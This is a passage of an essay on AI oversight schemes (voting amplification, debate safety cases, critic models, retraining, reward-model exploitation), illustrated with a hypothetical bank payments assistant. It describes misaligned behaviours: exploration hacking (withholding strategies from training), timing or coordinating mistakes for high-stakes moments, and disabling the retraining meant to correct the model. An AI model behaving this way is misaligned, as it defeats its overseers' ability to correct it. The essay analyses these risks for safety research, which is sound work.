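Christiano's remedy is to have three copies of the model discuss each decision and vote. In the best case, where their failures are independent and any two sound copies can agree on a good answer, this reduces the error rate ε to about 3ε². A full round then turns ε into about 30ε², so the error rate falls only if it starts below 1/30, or about 3%. An error rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while an error rate of 5% rises to 7.5% and then 17%. Amplification therefore requires a learner whose error rate starts below a threshold of this kind and stays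 below it after each retraining.

The vote can also fail if one faulty copy is much more capable than the others and persuades them. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes the chance failure of a single copy, which the others can outvote, from situations that affect all the copies at once. For example, a forged document that deceives one copy of the bank's assistant will probably deceive all three.

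### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The debate directs the person's attention to the disputed point. In the prime-counting example, an opponent that correctly treated 1 as not prime could choose which half to dispute at each step, and would reach 1 after 13 choices instead of about 8,000 random attempts. If both models treated 1 as prime, neither would dispute it.

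Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else debate would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four claims:

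1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, at most a fraction ε′ of their answers are wrong.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to unacceptable harm.

The third and fourth claims hold only if the stakes are low. Debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it after every k actions. With ρ as the most that one action can cost, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order

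ρk√T + ρε′T.

The ρk√T term is Christiano's bound for low stakes, and its average per decision shrinks over time. The ρε′T term comes from wrong verdicts in the debates, and retraining on those verdicts does not shrink its average. If the bank used debate for its 3.65 million payments a year, with ρ = 100 dollars and ε′ = 1%, this term alone would allow losses of 3.65 million dollars a year.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that would teach people to spot its own false claims. The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, that is evidence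 it had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim depends on the human judges. The researchers expect random errors to average out over training, but they need a limit on systematic errors, such as a bias towards certain kinds of argument. Developers could test judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known, though the results may not carry over to other subjects. The claim also requires that debaters cannot win with arguments whose flaws are too hard for either side to find.

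Buhl and colleagues suggest two measures for high-stakes settings. Developers could hold the debates over candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They could also use the methods that reveal exploration hacking to find inputs on which the model would misbehave, and train on those in advance. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" that either will work. Any such filter would be weaker if its checks shared errors. The safety case already proposes repeating the debate about each finished paper and using the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false paper 10% of the time, three debates would miss one in 1,000, but if all three missed the same false papers, they would still miss one in ten.

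### Mistakes at the worst moment

A low error rate may not be enough even for the offline agent. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and it takes 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper. Ten bad actions in every run would do no serious harm. But over 100 runs, the same average allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that put them all in one run could sabotage that paper. The safety case therefore works only if the agent cannot coordinate its errors across runs.

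The most serious objection to relying on a bound on mistakes is that it limits how many mistakes happen but not when they happen. On Arbital, Christiano describes a predictor that does at least as well overall as any human, and much better on some trivial detail. Its advantage on that detail lets it make completely wrong predictions when someone needs it for an important decision, and still match humans overall. Similarly, if the bank's assistant made 100 fewer mistakes a day on gift cards than the bank's staff, it could mishandle all 50 irrecoverable transfers and still make fewer mistakes in total.

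In reply, Christiano proposes comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself as well as with humans. For the bank, one modification would be to follow the staff on irrecoverable transfers and the assistant on everything else. It would make up to 50 fewer mistakes a day, so an assistant with low regret against it could not keep mishandling transfers. Christiano calls this approach unsatisfying. Someone has to make sure that the comparison includes the right modification, and the regret bound still permits some bad transfers.

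A model might also choose when to make mistakes. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles by allowing them one child for each solution. The humans would come to care about many things besides puzzles, and if they learned of the arrangement, they might give a wrong answer to escape. Training likewise keeps whichever models perform well. One model may perform well because it does what the developers intended, and another because good performance is the best way to survive. The two behave alike until selection weakens or the second finds another way to survive.

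Christiano replies on Arbital that, as long as training continues, each lapse still counts against the model that commits it and favors the honest one. In a weighted majority, for example, a dishonest model that starts with 1,000 times the honest one's weight and loses half its weight with each mistake can misbehave about ten times before the honest model catches up. This assumes that training can find an honest model, and Christiano notes that it might instead get stuck on a poor solution. Ten lapses would cost the bank at most 1,000 dollars on refundable payments but could ruin it on irrecoverable transfers. A single lapse that disabled the retraining would prevent the honest model from catching up.

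### Giving a critic several chances

Christiano's *Handling errors with arguments* describes a scheme in which one model, Alice, proposes each action and another, Bob, may challenge it. If Bob doesn't challenge it, Alice earns 1 and Bob earns 0. If Bob does, they argue before a human arbiter, and the winner earns 1 while the loser earns −1. If the arbiter can recognise the better argument and each model's regret is at most R, the number of bad actions and the number of disputes are both of order R.

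To eliminate the remaining bad actions, the overseer gives Bob R separate chances to challenge each proposal. If Bob passed up all of them on a bad proposal, that failure would use up all the regret he is allowed. Christiano compares Bob to a mixture of many models. With R = 20, at least 5% of the mixture must be sensible, so 20 draws will probably include a sensible model that objects. If the draws are independent, the chance is only guaranteed to be at least 64%. Guaranteeing a 99% chance takes 90 draws, and each draw may take as much computing time as Alice's original decision.

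The method is useless if regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For N decisions with R chances each, there are RN rounds, so R = √(RN), which gives R = N. The human would then have to take part in every decision. Christiano expects slower growth when there is a clear gap between acceptable and bad actions, but says the proposal's value depends entirely on this. Oversight would also take less effort if Bob checked every action for irreparable harm but judged overall quality only occasionally.

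### Can retraining correct a capable system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that such schemes can work at all. His general objection in 2018, recorded in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, was that each of Christiano's answers seemed to solve one difficulty by making another worse. He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work.

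Yudkowsky's objection to the learner itself is that training a model to do X produces something that mostly does X but fails strangely on some ordinary-looking inputs. A powerful system's search for unusual plans will lead it to those inputs. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want many other things. Yudkowsky also didn't expect a complicated recursive scheme to start working within the six months or so that a leading project might be able to spare.

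Christiano replied that retraining is meant to handle this. Developers would train the model on the inputs that its unusual plans produce, and the evidence he knew of suggested that neural networks adapt about as well as a regret bound would predict. The method doesn't have to work on the first try, because developers can practise on smaller systems whose failures are not catastrophic. He agreed that the problem is harder when the model fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. For that case, he hopes to train models that keep a wide margin from any such action, which may be much easier than getting every decision exactly right. Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods will scale up without much continuing work, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be below one in ten.

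Another critic pointed out that splitting a large task into small decisions protects against scattered errors, but not against many of them going wrong together. Measurements of shared errors since 2018 have strengthened this objection.

The recovery experiments partly support both sides. The quick reversal of emergent misalignment fits Christiano's view, while the backdoors that survived clean training fit Yudkowsky's, because the strange behaviour remained on inputs that the retraining did not include. Neither kind of experiment tested a model that could interfere with its own retraining, which is the case that matters most to both Christiano and Yudkowsky.

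### Does human feedback make up for a flawed reward model?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a model may learn to exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. Critics reply that the method already tolerates such faults well, because people see the bad answers and mark them down, and the next reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, faults only increase the amount of human feedback that training needs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce that amount. The critics also doubt that temporarily learning an exploit has any lasting effect on a model.

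FAR.AI's side accepts much of this for the simple case, in which people keep judging the model's latest answers. They think that, at worst, the model would move from one exploit to the next and end up useless, but probably not very dangerous. However, they think the extra feedback could add a very large overhead, perhaps growing exponentially, whereas the overhead of a robust reward model would grow linearly. They also point out that people can correct an exploit only if they recognise it, which they can't do when the work is too complex for them to judge.

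Developers can test part of this by counting how many human comparisons it takes to remove each exploit and checking whether that number rises as models become more capable. In experiments, rewarding wrong answers has caused broad misalignment, which is some evidence against the claim that exploits have no wider effect. In the bank's case, the critics' argument holds for gift cards, where staff can recognise a bad approval, but not for long traces that no employee can follow.

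### A checklist for each part of a scheme

A scheme is easier to judge when each part must meet only one requirement: bounded mistakes, no irreparable mistake, or tolerance of a stated corruption. The last column applies the checklist to the payments assistant, using the earlier estimates and invented test results.

| Part of the scheme | Requirement | Evidence that would show it is met | At the bank |
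|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people can reverse | Bounded mistakes | Review rate, latency and measured losses for each kind of decision, plus a recovery test | Refundable payments: met at about 12,500 dollars for a fraud that comes in 20 times a day, but not for sudden bursts |
| Decisions that nobody can reverse | No irreparable mistake | A barrier outside the model, with tests that try to get past it | Irrecoverable transfers: two staff must approve each one, so the remaining risk is a theft that deceives both |
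| Decisions that affect feedback or retraining | No irreparable mistake | Permissions that the model cannot change | Payments to the firm that supplies the reviewers: not met until staff take them over |
| Learning from people's labels | Tolerance of a stated corruption | Error rates for each kind of decision, and a certificate or dose-response curve | Scattered errors of 5% and fewer than 150 planted approvals, if the planting experiment gives that threshold |
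| Learning from a model's verdicts | Tolerance of a stated corruption | Expert audits of current answers throughout training | Theft tracing: not met, since the verifier's false positive rate rose from 20% to 83% |
| Combining many sub-answers | Tolerance of a stated corruption | The error rate per sub-answer, and the share of errors that all copies make | Traces of 128 steps: not met with single answers that are wrong 1% of the time |
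| A critic or second checker | Bounded mistakes | How often it accepts wrong answers that the other model also accepts | Unknown until experts label a sample of answers that both models accepted |

A good record is weak evidence that a model will never make an irreparable mistake. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one theft in 1,000, the bank would have to test it on about 3,000 thefts without a miss. Only about 37 of the bank's irrecoverable transfers a year would go to thieves, so collecting 3,000 real cases would take about 80 years. Staging thefts would be quicker, but would not cover methods that thieves have not invented yet.

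Changing the decision is often easier than proving the model safe. If the bank held each irrecoverable transfer for 24 hours, customers could report some thefts in time to stop them. For any kind of theft that customers reliably reported within a day, it would then be enough for the model to make a bounded number of mistakes.
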